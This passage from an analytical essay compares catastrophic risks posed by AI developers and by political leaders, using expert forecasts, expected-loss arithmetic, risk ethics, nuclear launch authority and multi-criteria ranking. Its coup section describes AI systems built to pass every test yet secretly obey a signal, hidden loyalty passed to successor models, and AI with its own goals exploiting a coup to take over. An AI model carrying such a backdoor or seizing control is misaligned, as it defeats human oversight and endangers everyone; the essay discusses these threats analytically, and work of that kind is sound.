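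Smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, usually less pessimistic than the experts, said 70%, and the public said 35%. The panel most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The panel's median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

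### The warnings of September 2026

The best-known estimates are much higher than these forecasts and are supported by less evidence. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives were more frightened in private than in public, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Both quotations are from Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

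Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon's post, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post gave no probability, but the presenter in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) attributed the 10% to Coxon. Coxon wrote about what could happen by about 2030 and what other people believed, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending in about 2036. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but that current models carried little risk, according to Thairath Online's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026), which relayed a BBC report.

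The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly describes Hubinger's figure as a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. It is also an outlier, because even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the 2026 panel gives the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100 no higher a probability than Hubinger gives extinction within ten years.

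In his last claim, Coxon ranks AI developers above every political leader, including those with nuclear weapons. He might be right, but he didn't compare AI with war in any detail. Yann LeCun takes the opposite view in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), calling an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", though he didn't give a number for either one.

Insiders' warnings deserve to be taken seriously, partly because insiders see models before the public does. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. A warning from someone who has become more worried is better evidence than one from someone who always was. But people who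 choose to work on AI safety were probably worried before they started, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, asked whether the warnings were marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused the company of frightening people to get rules that suit it. Coxon's case doesn't fit these suspicions well, because he left two months before he would have received any shares, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Hubinger, however, still works at Anthropic. Whether someone gains or gives up money doesn't settle whether their warning is correct.

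The lack of detail is a bigger problem. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave no proof and named no project that should stop. Without such details, outsiders can't check his reasoning and can only decide whether to trust him.

It's also unclear what such numbers mean. Researchers call the chance of an AI disaster p(doom), but some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the figure at 10% to 20%, says that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios reported that 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty within a company, whereas most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

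A 10% risk estimate gives the same expected loss whether it is based on a long record or on ignorance, but new evidence should change it more easily if it is based on ignorance. One more safe flight should barely change the estimated risk for an airline that has already completed millions, but a single surprising experiment could reasonably halve or double someone's p(doom).

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its two writers, who have long criticised environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe and claim no special expertise in AI, think such estimates look precise and scientific but are neither. They argue that every prominent incident of dangerous AI behaviour happened while companies were training or testing models, and that there is no clear evidence of such behaviour in commercial models with reasonable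 safeguards. They think the fixation on extinction distracts from catastrophes people could cause by using AI as a weapon.

They also consider the term "misalignment" incoherent because researchers apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys instructions by hacking a website. This is a fair criticism of the term, but it doesn't show that either danger is unreal. Their argument about testing is stronger, but it holds only if the damage is contained. Testing a prototype aircraft to destruction is safe because the wreckage stays on the test site, whereas OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, a separate company.

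The writers' most convincing argument is that extinction is the wrong standard, since a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors. They consider the debate over whether p(doom) is 1% or 10% mostly a distraction, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone comparing AI developers and political leaders by expected loss.

### The probability at which the ranking flips

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, roughly the toll in the Rutgers team's most severe scenario. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not forecasts. The expected loss is:

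0.01 × 5,000,000,000 = 50 million deaths

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. It has the same expected loss if its probability is:

50,000,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.6%

If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%, the expected loss is 8.2 million deaths, and the war is about six times as bad. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 820 million deaths, and AI is about 16 times as bad. The two are equally bad at about 0.6%. Serious people give estimates both above and below that figure, so they can agree completely about nuclear war and still disagree about which danger is worse.

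The break-even point also moves with the assumptions about the war. This table gives the chance of extinction from AI that would match each version:

| Chance of war | War kills 360 million | War kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 3% |

The lower toll counts only direct deaths in the Rutgers team's largest war and excludes deaths from famine. Anyone who doubts that the soot would cause a famine therefore has more reason to rank AI first, even though their estimate of the risk from AI hasn't changed.

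The tournament's forecasts also don't settle which risk is greater, because even one group's forecasts can support either ranking. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum under the definition, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 imply an expected loss of about 46 million deaths from AI and 38 million from nuclear war. If it kills 2 billion people instead, they imply about 66 million deaths from AI and 85 million from nuclear war. Combining medians like this is only a rough method.

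A fair comparison should also match worst cases with worst cases and typical years with typical years, over the same period. Comparing extinction from AI with an ordinary year of a presidency makes any AI developer look monstrous, because most presidents don't start a nuclear war in any given year. An AI company looks harmless, however, if one of its ordinary years is compared with the Second World War. If the comparison includes probabilities, it should include them for both actors.

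### When tiny or unfounded probabilities take over

Some people reject expected loss altogether when the stakes are enormous. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a case called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people unless you hand over your wallet. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he can do it, that comes to 1,000 expected deaths, so minimizing expected loss means handing over the wallet. If you refuse, he can threaten more people. A method is clearly flawed if it lets anyone win an argument by naming a bigger disaster.

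One response is to ignore any probability below a certain level, such as one in 100,000. But people can divide a risk into pieces small enough to fall below that level. A danger with a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year has about a one in 365,000 chance of happening today, so someone who applied the rule every day would ignore the danger all year.

The Pascal's mugging objection applies better to some estimates of AI risk than to others. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, which is small enough to raise the problem, but Hubinger's estimate of 10% is not. Freitas-Groff argues that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because even fairly ordinary reference classes imply a probability too large to dismiss.

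A more serious objection to the high estimates is that they may have no solid evidence behind them. Suppose someone can't choose between 0.1% and 10% and takes the average, which is about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 1% instead. Freitas-Groff's averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines the reference classes. They cover the period to 2070, so they don't match the example exactly, but they fall on both sides of its 0.6% break-even point. The choice of averaging method, which has nothing to do with AI, could therefore determine which actor looks more dangerous.

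Ignoring a probability because it is uncertain still means acting on an assumption about it. A government that spends nothing on AI risk because the numbers are unfounded acts as if it knew the risk was close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that than Hubinger has for 10%. In the example, anyone who ranks nuclear war first by expected loss is assuming that the chance of extinction from AI is below 0.6%.

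This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid the question by refusing to give a number, but it doesn't justify any particular number. It also applies to AI's possible benefits. AI might prevent disasters, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, and the probability of that is just as hard to establish. Someone who counts speculative harms from AI but leaves out speculative benefits is also betting on probabilities they don't know.

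## Who answers for the risk, and who can stop it?

Most of the people whom AI developers and political leaders put at risk have not agreed to it. Voters and courts can remove or overrule the leaders of democracies, while AI developers answer mainly to their investors and to laws that are still weak. But the checks on leaders are slow, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a US president who orders a nuclear strike. Some of the worst AI risks arise only if a company acts and a government allows it, so either could prevent the harm.

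### When is it acceptable to put other people at risk?

An estimate of 1,000 expected deaths doesn't show whether the people at risk volunteered or had never heard of the danger. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says it makes a big difference whether someone who hopes to earn a fortune risks his own life or somebody else's.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only repairman who knows how to fix it, who would then have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or they can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected losses are:

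Repairman: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 deaths

Neighbours: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths

Sending in the repairman would minimise expected loss. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to make one man face almost certain death.

He starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, since anyone who drives through a town slightly endangers everyone in it. Steigleder also argues in *Risk and Rights* that an absolute right would drastically restrict people's freedom. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work either, because each person could veto the neighbours' cars and coal fires.

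Hansson therefore looks for conditions that override the right, and concludes that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The system has to benefit the person exposed because requiring only a benefit to society as a whole would let a company poison one village to enrich another. Requiring every single risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for you. But people can trade risks. You and the stranger put up with each other's driving, or you each live near a factory that makes the other's medicine. The system also has to be equitable because such trades could still allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing from it.

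Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't specify how large a fair share would be. It is also hard to apply to extinction, because people can't use benefits after they die. But it requires anyone who imposes a risk to explain what each person at risk gets in return.

### Who agreed to these risks?

Voters in a democracy authorise a leader to take some risks on their behalf. They know that the winner will command the armed forces, and people who voted for the loser usually accept that the election was a fair way to decide. This authorisation is very general, since voters are not asked about the chance of nuclear war. Still, they get national defence in return and, unlike a dictator's subjects, can choose someone else at the next election.

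Foreigners have no vote either. In the Rutgers team's scenarios, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan causes famine in countries that took no part in it. Some countries are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, but a farmer in Nigeria could starve because of a war between states that have never protected him. By Hansson's rule, that risk is hard to justify no matter how democratic those states are.

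People can choose whether to use a chatbot, but the gravest risks from AI also fall on those who don't use it. Someone who has never touched a computer could die in a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI. The developers can reply that nobody held a referendum on cars or electricity, and that elected governments could restrict AI if voters wanted them to. That is a reasonable reply to an American voter but a poor one to a Nigerian farmer, who has no say in how the United States controls its AI or its missiles.

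Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decisions, and then looking for troubling combinations. For AI developers and elected leaders, the result is roughly this:

| Group | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI executives and investors | Yes | Profit and influence | Yes |
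| AI users | Yes | Useful tools | Only as customers and voters |
| People who don't use AI | Yes | Perhaps later, through better medicine | Only as voters |
| An elected leader | Yes, but often has a bunker | Power | Yes |
| That leader's voters | Yes | Defence | At elections |
| Foreigners | Yes | Protection, if they are allies | No |

AI executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. But sharing the risk doesn't excuse imposing it on people who haven't consented, just as risking his own life doesn't excuse a drunk driver for endangering pedestrians.

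In October 2026, Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). He said he would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but that he found the gravest dangers unacceptable, such as a serious loss of human control over AI. He also rejected the idea that one company should hold the technology and share out the gains.

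Altman is right that a useful technology can be worth having even if it does some harm. But he weighs total benefits against total harm, which Hansson thinks is not enough. Suppose AI makes users and shareholders $30 billion better off each year and helps criminals steal $10 billion from pensioners. The net gain is $20 billion, but the pensioners are $10 billion worse off unless someone compensates them. If AI also gives those pensioners much better medical care, they might be better off overall. That depends partly on governments, which decide how much to tax AI profits and who gets the care.

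Altman's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable harm is sensible, but a company can't always separate the two. An improvement that makes a model better at finding a cure might also make it better at hacking and harder to control. OpenAI then has to decide how much risk of unacceptable harm to take for the benefits, and most of the people at risk have no part in that decision.

### What holds each actor back?

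The main checks on both actors have serious weaknesses:

| Check | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Remove a leader peacefully | They are years apart, and dictators rig or cancel them |
| Courts | Block unlawful orders | They are slow and need the government to obey |
| Term limits | Force a leader to leave on a fixed date | A leader in a final term no longer has to win votes |
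| Company boards | Dismiss a chief executive | Staff and investors may side with the executive |
| Investors | Stop funding a company | They may profit from taking risks |
| Laws on AI | Fine a company or ban a product | Lawmakers often know less than the company |
| Competition | Take customers from a bad product | It also takes customers from a cautious company |

The checks on leaders vary widely between countries. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping has never faced a competitive national election. An American president faces both courts and a term limit, but these would do little to stop a president from starting a nuclear war soon after taking office.

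OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out without wrecking the company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control AI companies, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight. Outsiders could check a company's conduct against such a promise, but a board may be able to change a promise it no longer wants to keep.

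The law has a similar weakness. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay very critical of the industry, points out that California's SB 53 lets developers write and amend their own safety standards. The campaign group PauseAI thinks OpenAI breached its own standards by releasing a coding model, and wants California's attorney general to investigate. Although this is only an accusation, it shows one advantage of making companies publish their standards, since campaigners would otherwise have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

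A developer can also do a great deal with a model before releasing it. *Dispatches* reports that an executive order of June 2026 requires a 30-day security review before the general release of the most powerful models. That review comes too late if the danger comes from the company's internal use of the model, and customers can't boycott a model they don't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of models that companies use internally, warns that developers could acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that states have.

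### Who can stop a US nuclear launch?

Only the US president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. He can ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, according to a briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior military leaders, who would describe the threat and his options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a case, known as the football, that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president would choose a plan and prove his identity with codes from a card called the biscuit. The order would then go to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which would prepare the weapons for launch.

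Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that the other steps would leave the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

Officers must obey only lawful orders, so in principle they could resist an illegal one. But the Congressional Research Service considers legal doubts more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president can also order a first strike when nobody is attacking the United States. He would then have far more time to consult people, but no law requires him to.

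The policy of giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike dates from 1948, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. The government reaffirmed it in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* reports that 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with it. The report also gives examples of how the system depends on one fallible person. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his launch codes for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held the card with his codes, and the FBI later found it in a bin.

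Supporters think the system helps prevent war because an enemy knows the United States could retaliate before losing its missiles or leaders. They add that the president can choose to wait and would be unlikely to treat an unclear warning as an all-out attack. Critics reply that false alarms have happened several times and that nobody should have to make such a decision in a few minutes.

The strongest case for sole authority concerns retaliation, but the same authority covers a first strike. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced, would ban spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The ban wouldn't apply if the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United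 States or certain allies. This wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban would apply to a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, when time is shortest.

No AI executive has comparable power today. Training a frontier model takes months and depends on many employees, who can object, talk to journalists or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. This is an advantage of company decisions over nuclear ones, but it could disappear if AI systems replaced the employees.

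### How could AI help someone seize power?

Coups usually fail if enough people refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems had been doing the troops' work, they might have carried out the order.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could remove the need for human cooperation. It could be openly loyal to one leader, it could be secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could be the only people with access to its most dangerous abilities. The opportunities differ for heads of state and company executives:

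| Route | Head of state | Company executive |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally | Has no army or civil service to replace |
| Secret loyalty | Needs help from the people who build the systems | Hides it in systems that the army later buys |
| Exclusive access | Takes control of a developer's best systems | Keeps the best systems inside the company |

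A president who tried the first route could start legally by buying military robots to save soldiers' lives. He could then insist that they follow his orders directly, perhaps because a crisis required quick action. Once the robots could defeat the remaining human soldiers, he could ignore the courts or cancel an election. Officials might make the dangerous decision years before the coup, when they chose whether the robots would obey the president or the constitution.

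An executive would have to be more secretive. He could have a system trained to behave normally in every test but obey him when he gave a signal. If the army used it to control weapons, he would gain military force without holding a military command. If the company used the system to help build its next one, it might pass on the hidden loyalty. This would be difficult today because many engineers could notice, but it would become easier if AI did most of their work.

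*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical case of the third route, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it for their own ends. They might begin by hacking rivals or planning a political campaign. A company might also gain power without a coup, and much of what it did could be legal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the developer of a leading AI system could use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file an enormous number of patents and shape regulations in its favour.

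An executive who controls the AI and a head of state who controls the army could also work together. Davidson and colleagues recommend defences against all these plots. Companies could set rules against using AI for a coup, have auditors check for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The recommendation to share supports Altman's case against leaving the technology with a single company, but each additional group with access could also misuse the system or let someone steal it.

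A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup could lead to a loss of control over AI. An AI system that obeyed the plotters would be under control, but the plotters would have to trust AI systems with great power, and they couldn't easily use other people to supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take over. An ambitious politician could therefore cause a loss of control that the developer would have avoided.

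The Soviet example supports the idea that people can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but it doesn't show that anyone could build an AI army or hide an AI's loyalty well enough to fool auditors. The danger depends on whether AI can do the jobs of the people who might refuse before governments learn to supervise it. If it can, a new ruler might also stay in power far longer than past dictators.

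### Amodei's list of actors

Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize or keep power. He considers how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression. His order, from the greatest danger to the least, is:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs.
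2. **Democracies with advanced AI.** Amodei wants them to have AI for defence, but he fears that their governments could turn it on their own people. Because the tools need so few operators, a government could get around the usual safeguards.
3. **Other non-democracies with large data centres.** They can't build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run existing models on them.
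4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the computers and the expertise, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to make this list. Parts of it suit him. Keeping advanced chips from China, as he recommends, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the democratic governments he wants to give AI to are potential customers. But he also ranks the US government, which regulates his company, above AI companies, and warns that companies could use their products to brainwash people. A self-interested list can still be right, so it is better to check whether his reasons support the order.

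The top of the list is fairly well supported, because China combines advanced AI with a repressive state. The bottom is less well supported. Companies rank below countries that merely host data centres, even though companies have much better access to AI. That order is right only if having a state matters more than having the best models, which is reasonable if an executive has no way to acquire an army. If he could make the software that an army buys secretly loyal to him, lacking a state would matter much less, and companies should move up.

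Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's use of AI. Repression at home doesn't show that the same government is the greatest danger to everyone else. For that, he would need evidence of how it is likely to treat other countries. Helping democracies outclass China militarily could also lead China to arm faster, even if both sides think they are defending themselves.

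The list covers only the misuse of AI for power. Amodei discusses loss of control separately, so he could consistently think that China is the most likely to build an AI dictatorship and that the developers are the most likely to lose control of a system.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February 2026 by designating the company a national security threat to the supply chain. *Dispatches* reports that they banned Anthropic and any business that used its AI from government contracts.

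Someone who mainly fears political leaders will see a company trying to stop a government from acquiring dangerous powers. The two uses the company refused are close to what a president would need for the first route to a coup. The government's response also gave other companies a financial reason to agree to more uses.

But there is a serious argument on the government's side. Voters choose the president and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and weapons, while nobody outside Anthropic chose its executives. If a supplier could decide how an elected government defends the country, an executive with worse values than Amodei could use the same power for worse ends. The argument is strongest when the use is clearly lawful and Congress and the courts can supervise it, and weakest when the technology lets a president escape that supervision, which is what Amodei fears.

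The refusal may not have prevented much. *Dispatches* says that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not, and that Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. One company's refusal is a weak check if the government can go to its rivals. But the government was also constrained, because it and its suppliers already used Anthropic's Claude so widely that the writer expected the ban to fail.

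### Trump and the call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to give safety work time to catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed. President Trump was unwilling to help, and said that the people raising these dangers were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

Each developer could have slowed down without Trump's help. No law requires OpenAI to train a more capable model, so the companies can't blame the president for everything they build. Their best excuse is that slowing down alone may lose a company customers and staff to rivals without making anyone much safer. Developers could try to agree on a slower pace, but antitrust law might prevent it, and any company that didn't join would gain an advantage.

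A government can solve this problem by setting the same rules for every company in its territory. The president can't pass a law alone, but he can propose one, sign it or threaten to veto it. If Trump is right that the harms won't happen, a slowdown would delay AI's benefits for nothing. If he is wrong, he has turned down the chance to lead a response that no single company could organise. The developers would still be responsible for having built the systems.

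### How to divide a shared risk

Hansson's account of consent doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a government, because he sets aside harms with several contributing causes. Suppose there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe if a developer builds a system and a government permits it, and no risk if either refuses. Each then has a counterfactual contribution of 10 percentage points. Adding the two gives 20 points, twice the actual risk.

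The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this. It considers every order in which the actors could join, counts how much risk each adds when it joins, and takes the average:

| Order | Developer adds | Government adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer joins first | 0 | 10 |
| Government joins first | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Each gets 5 points, and the shares add up to 10.

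Now suppose five developers can largely replace one another. If one withdraws, the risk might fall only from 10% to 9%. Each developer's counterfactual contribution is then 1 percentage point, and the five contributions add up to 5 points, half the 10% risk. If the government has already given permission and we divide the risk only among the developers, each developer's Shapley value is 2 points.

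The government's share is larger than any developer's if we include it again. Suppose one developer alone would create a risk of 6%, and each additional developer would add 1 point, up to 10%. None of this risk exists without the government's permission. The government is equally likely to join after zero, one, two, three, four or five developers, so its share is:

(0 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10) / 6 ≈ 6.7 points

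The government gets two thirds of the total because nothing can replace its permission, while each developer has four rivals that could take its place. The five developers split the other 3.3 points, about 0.7 each.

This changes if the developers can move abroad. If they always act together and need permission from only one of two governments, the developers get 6.7 points and each government gets 1.7. One government's refusal would leave the risk at 10%, because the other could still say yes. If Trump's claim that China will build whatever America doesn't were true, it would reduce his share of the responsibility. It would also make an agreement with China much more valuable, because the two governments together could remove the whole risk.

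The Shapley value is useful when shares have to add up to a total, such as the cost of an insurance fund, but it is a bad guide to what an actor should do. In the first example, a president who looked only at his 5-point share would underestimate what he could achieve, because refusing permission would remove all 10 points. The Shapley value also treats building a dangerous system and failing to forbid one as equally important whenever the harm requires both. A developer that hid its test results from the government would get the same share as one that published them, although the developer that hid them would deserve far more of the blame.

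## Can the criteria be combined into one ranking?

The criteria can be combined into one ranking, but only by deciding how much each one matters, and reasonable people disagree about that. Of the five cases below, loss of control over AI ranks first under most rules for combining the criteria, mainly because its worst version kills everyone. Mass repression moves from last place to first if likelihood is given enough weight.

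### Five cases

The table covers the ten years to the end of 2036.

| Case | Severity | Number affected | Breadth | Reversibility | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader orders a nuclear war | Mostly death | One city to over 5 billion people | One region to the whole world | Deaths are permanent, but survivors could probably rebuild | About 0.9% for a war that kills a tenth of humanity; unknown for smaller ones | Moderate: near misses, models and forecasts |
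| Mass repression inside one state | Prison, torture or death | Thousands to over a billion | One state | Often ends within decades, but the dead don't come back | Almost certain, since it is happening now | Strong |
| People lose control of an AI system | Minor losses to death | A few people to all 8.2 billion | One company to the whole world | Easy to impossible | Minor cases have happened; for extinction, one in a million to over 10% | Weak for the severe cases |
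| A company head seizes power with AI | Lost freedom, possibly death | One country to everyone | One country to the whole world | Unknown, possibly permanent | Unknown | Very weak: no precedent |
| A head of state seizes power with AI | Lost freedom, possibly death | One country to everyone | One country to the whole world | Unknown, possibly permanent | Unknown, though leaders often seize power without AI | Weak: many ordinary power grabs, none that relied on AI |

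"Unknown" means that nobody has a good basis for a number, not that the danger is small. The rules below leave the strength of the evidence out of the scoring because it shows how far the other ratings might change, not how bad the danger is.

Each row covers many possible events. A loss of control could mean a deleted database or the end of humanity, and averaging the two would not describe any possible event. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this problem by letting assessors assign several pairs of severity and likelihood to one scenario.

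### Dominance

One case dominates another if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, published by the Government Analysis Function for British civil servants, places a check for dominance immediately after the table of ratings is completed. The check doesn't require weighting the criteria, so people with very different values should be able to accept its results.

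Dominance settles very little here. Repression is the most likely of the five cases but also the narrowest, so it neither dominates any other case nor is dominated by one. Nuclear war is more severe than dictatorship for most victims, but dictatorship might be more permanent. Loss of control would dominate nuclear war if it were at least as likely, because extinction is worse than the largest nuclear war on number and reversibility and at least as bad on severity and breadth. Some estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are above the figure for nuclear war and others are below it, so nobody knows whether that condition is met.

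Seizure of power by a head of state and seizure by a company head come closest to a clear ranking. If both would do the same harm, the more likely one dominates. It isn't obvious which attempt is more likely to succeed, because a head of state has an army but a company head has better access to the AI. Amodei ranks companies last, and if he is right, seizure by a head of state dominates.

### A weighted sum

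In a weighted sum, an analyst scores each case on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. Morton's *Multiattribute value elicitation* describes a sum of scores as the typical way to value an option under several criteria.

Ranges are awkward to add up, so take one severe version of each case. The nuclear war kills 5 billion people, the repressive state puts 20 million people in camps, and the AI system kills everyone. Both seizures of power lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship in which most people live fairly normal lives but can never change the government. In these illustrative scores, 0 is the least bad of the five cases on that criterion and 10 is the worst:

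| Case | Severity | Number | Breadth | Permanence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Repression | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each seizure of power | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If near-certainty scores 10, a chance below 5% rounds to 0. The 0 for the seizures of power is only an assumption, because nobody knows how likely they are.

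With equal weights of 20%, loss of control scores 0.2 × (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 0) = 8.0. The next table compares equal weights with two alternatives, which give 40% to permanence or 60% to likelihood and divide the rest equally:

| Case | Equal weights | 40% on permanence | 60% on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 6.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Repression | 3.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Loss of control | 8.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
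| Each seizure of power | 6.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Nuclear war ranks just above the seizures of power when the criteria are weighted equally, but well below them when permanence gets 40% of the weight. Repression ranks above loss of control once likelihood gets more than about 47% of the weight.

The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends choosing weights by "swing weighting", which takes account of the gap between the best and worst cases on each criterion, not just how important the criterion is in general. If all five cases harmed almost the same number of people, the number harmed should get very little weight, however much deaths matter.

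If the weights ignore the gaps, removing one danger from the list can reorder the others, which is absurd because those dangers haven't changed. Suppose we remove repression, rescale the scores and keep equal weights. The war now has the fewest victims and the least permanent effects of the remaining cases, so its scores for number and permanence both fall to 0. Leaving likelihood aside, it drops below both seizures of power. Swing weighting prevents this by reducing the weights for number and permanence, because the gaps on those criteria are now smaller.

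A weighted sum also requires what Morton calls preferential independence, which roughly means that how people trade off some criteria doesn't depend on how a case scores on the others. Breadth doesn't meet this requirement, because spreading the deaths thinly may be better when 80 million people die but worse when billions die and the survivors need help from outside.

Adding likelihood to the other scores is a worse mistake. A cold that is certain to spread through one small town scores 10 for likelihood and 0 for everything else. If likelihood carries 60% of the weight, the cold gets 6.0 and human extinction gets 4.0. Likelihood should multiply the harm, as it does in expected loss.

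Multiplying these particular scores wouldn't work either. With equal weights on the first four criteria, extinction scores 10 and repression 1.25, so extinction comes out only eight times as bad as putting 20 million people in camps. But the earlier conversion into lost years of life equates those camps with about 2.5 million deaths, which makes extinction over 3,000 times as bad.

### Putting irreversible harm first

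Another rule ranks the cases by permanence and uses the other criteria only to break ties. In the table, loss of control and the two seizures of power tie for most permanent. Loss of control ranks first because it is the most severe of the three. Nuclear war comes fourth and repression last.

The best argument for this rule is that survivors who can still correct their mistakes may eventually repair even terrible damage. But the rule needs a narrow definition of "irreversible". Every death is permanent, so a broad definition would rank a single murder as worse than the temporary imprisonment of a million people. It makes more sense to reserve the term for extinction and for regimes or AI systems that nobody can ever remove.

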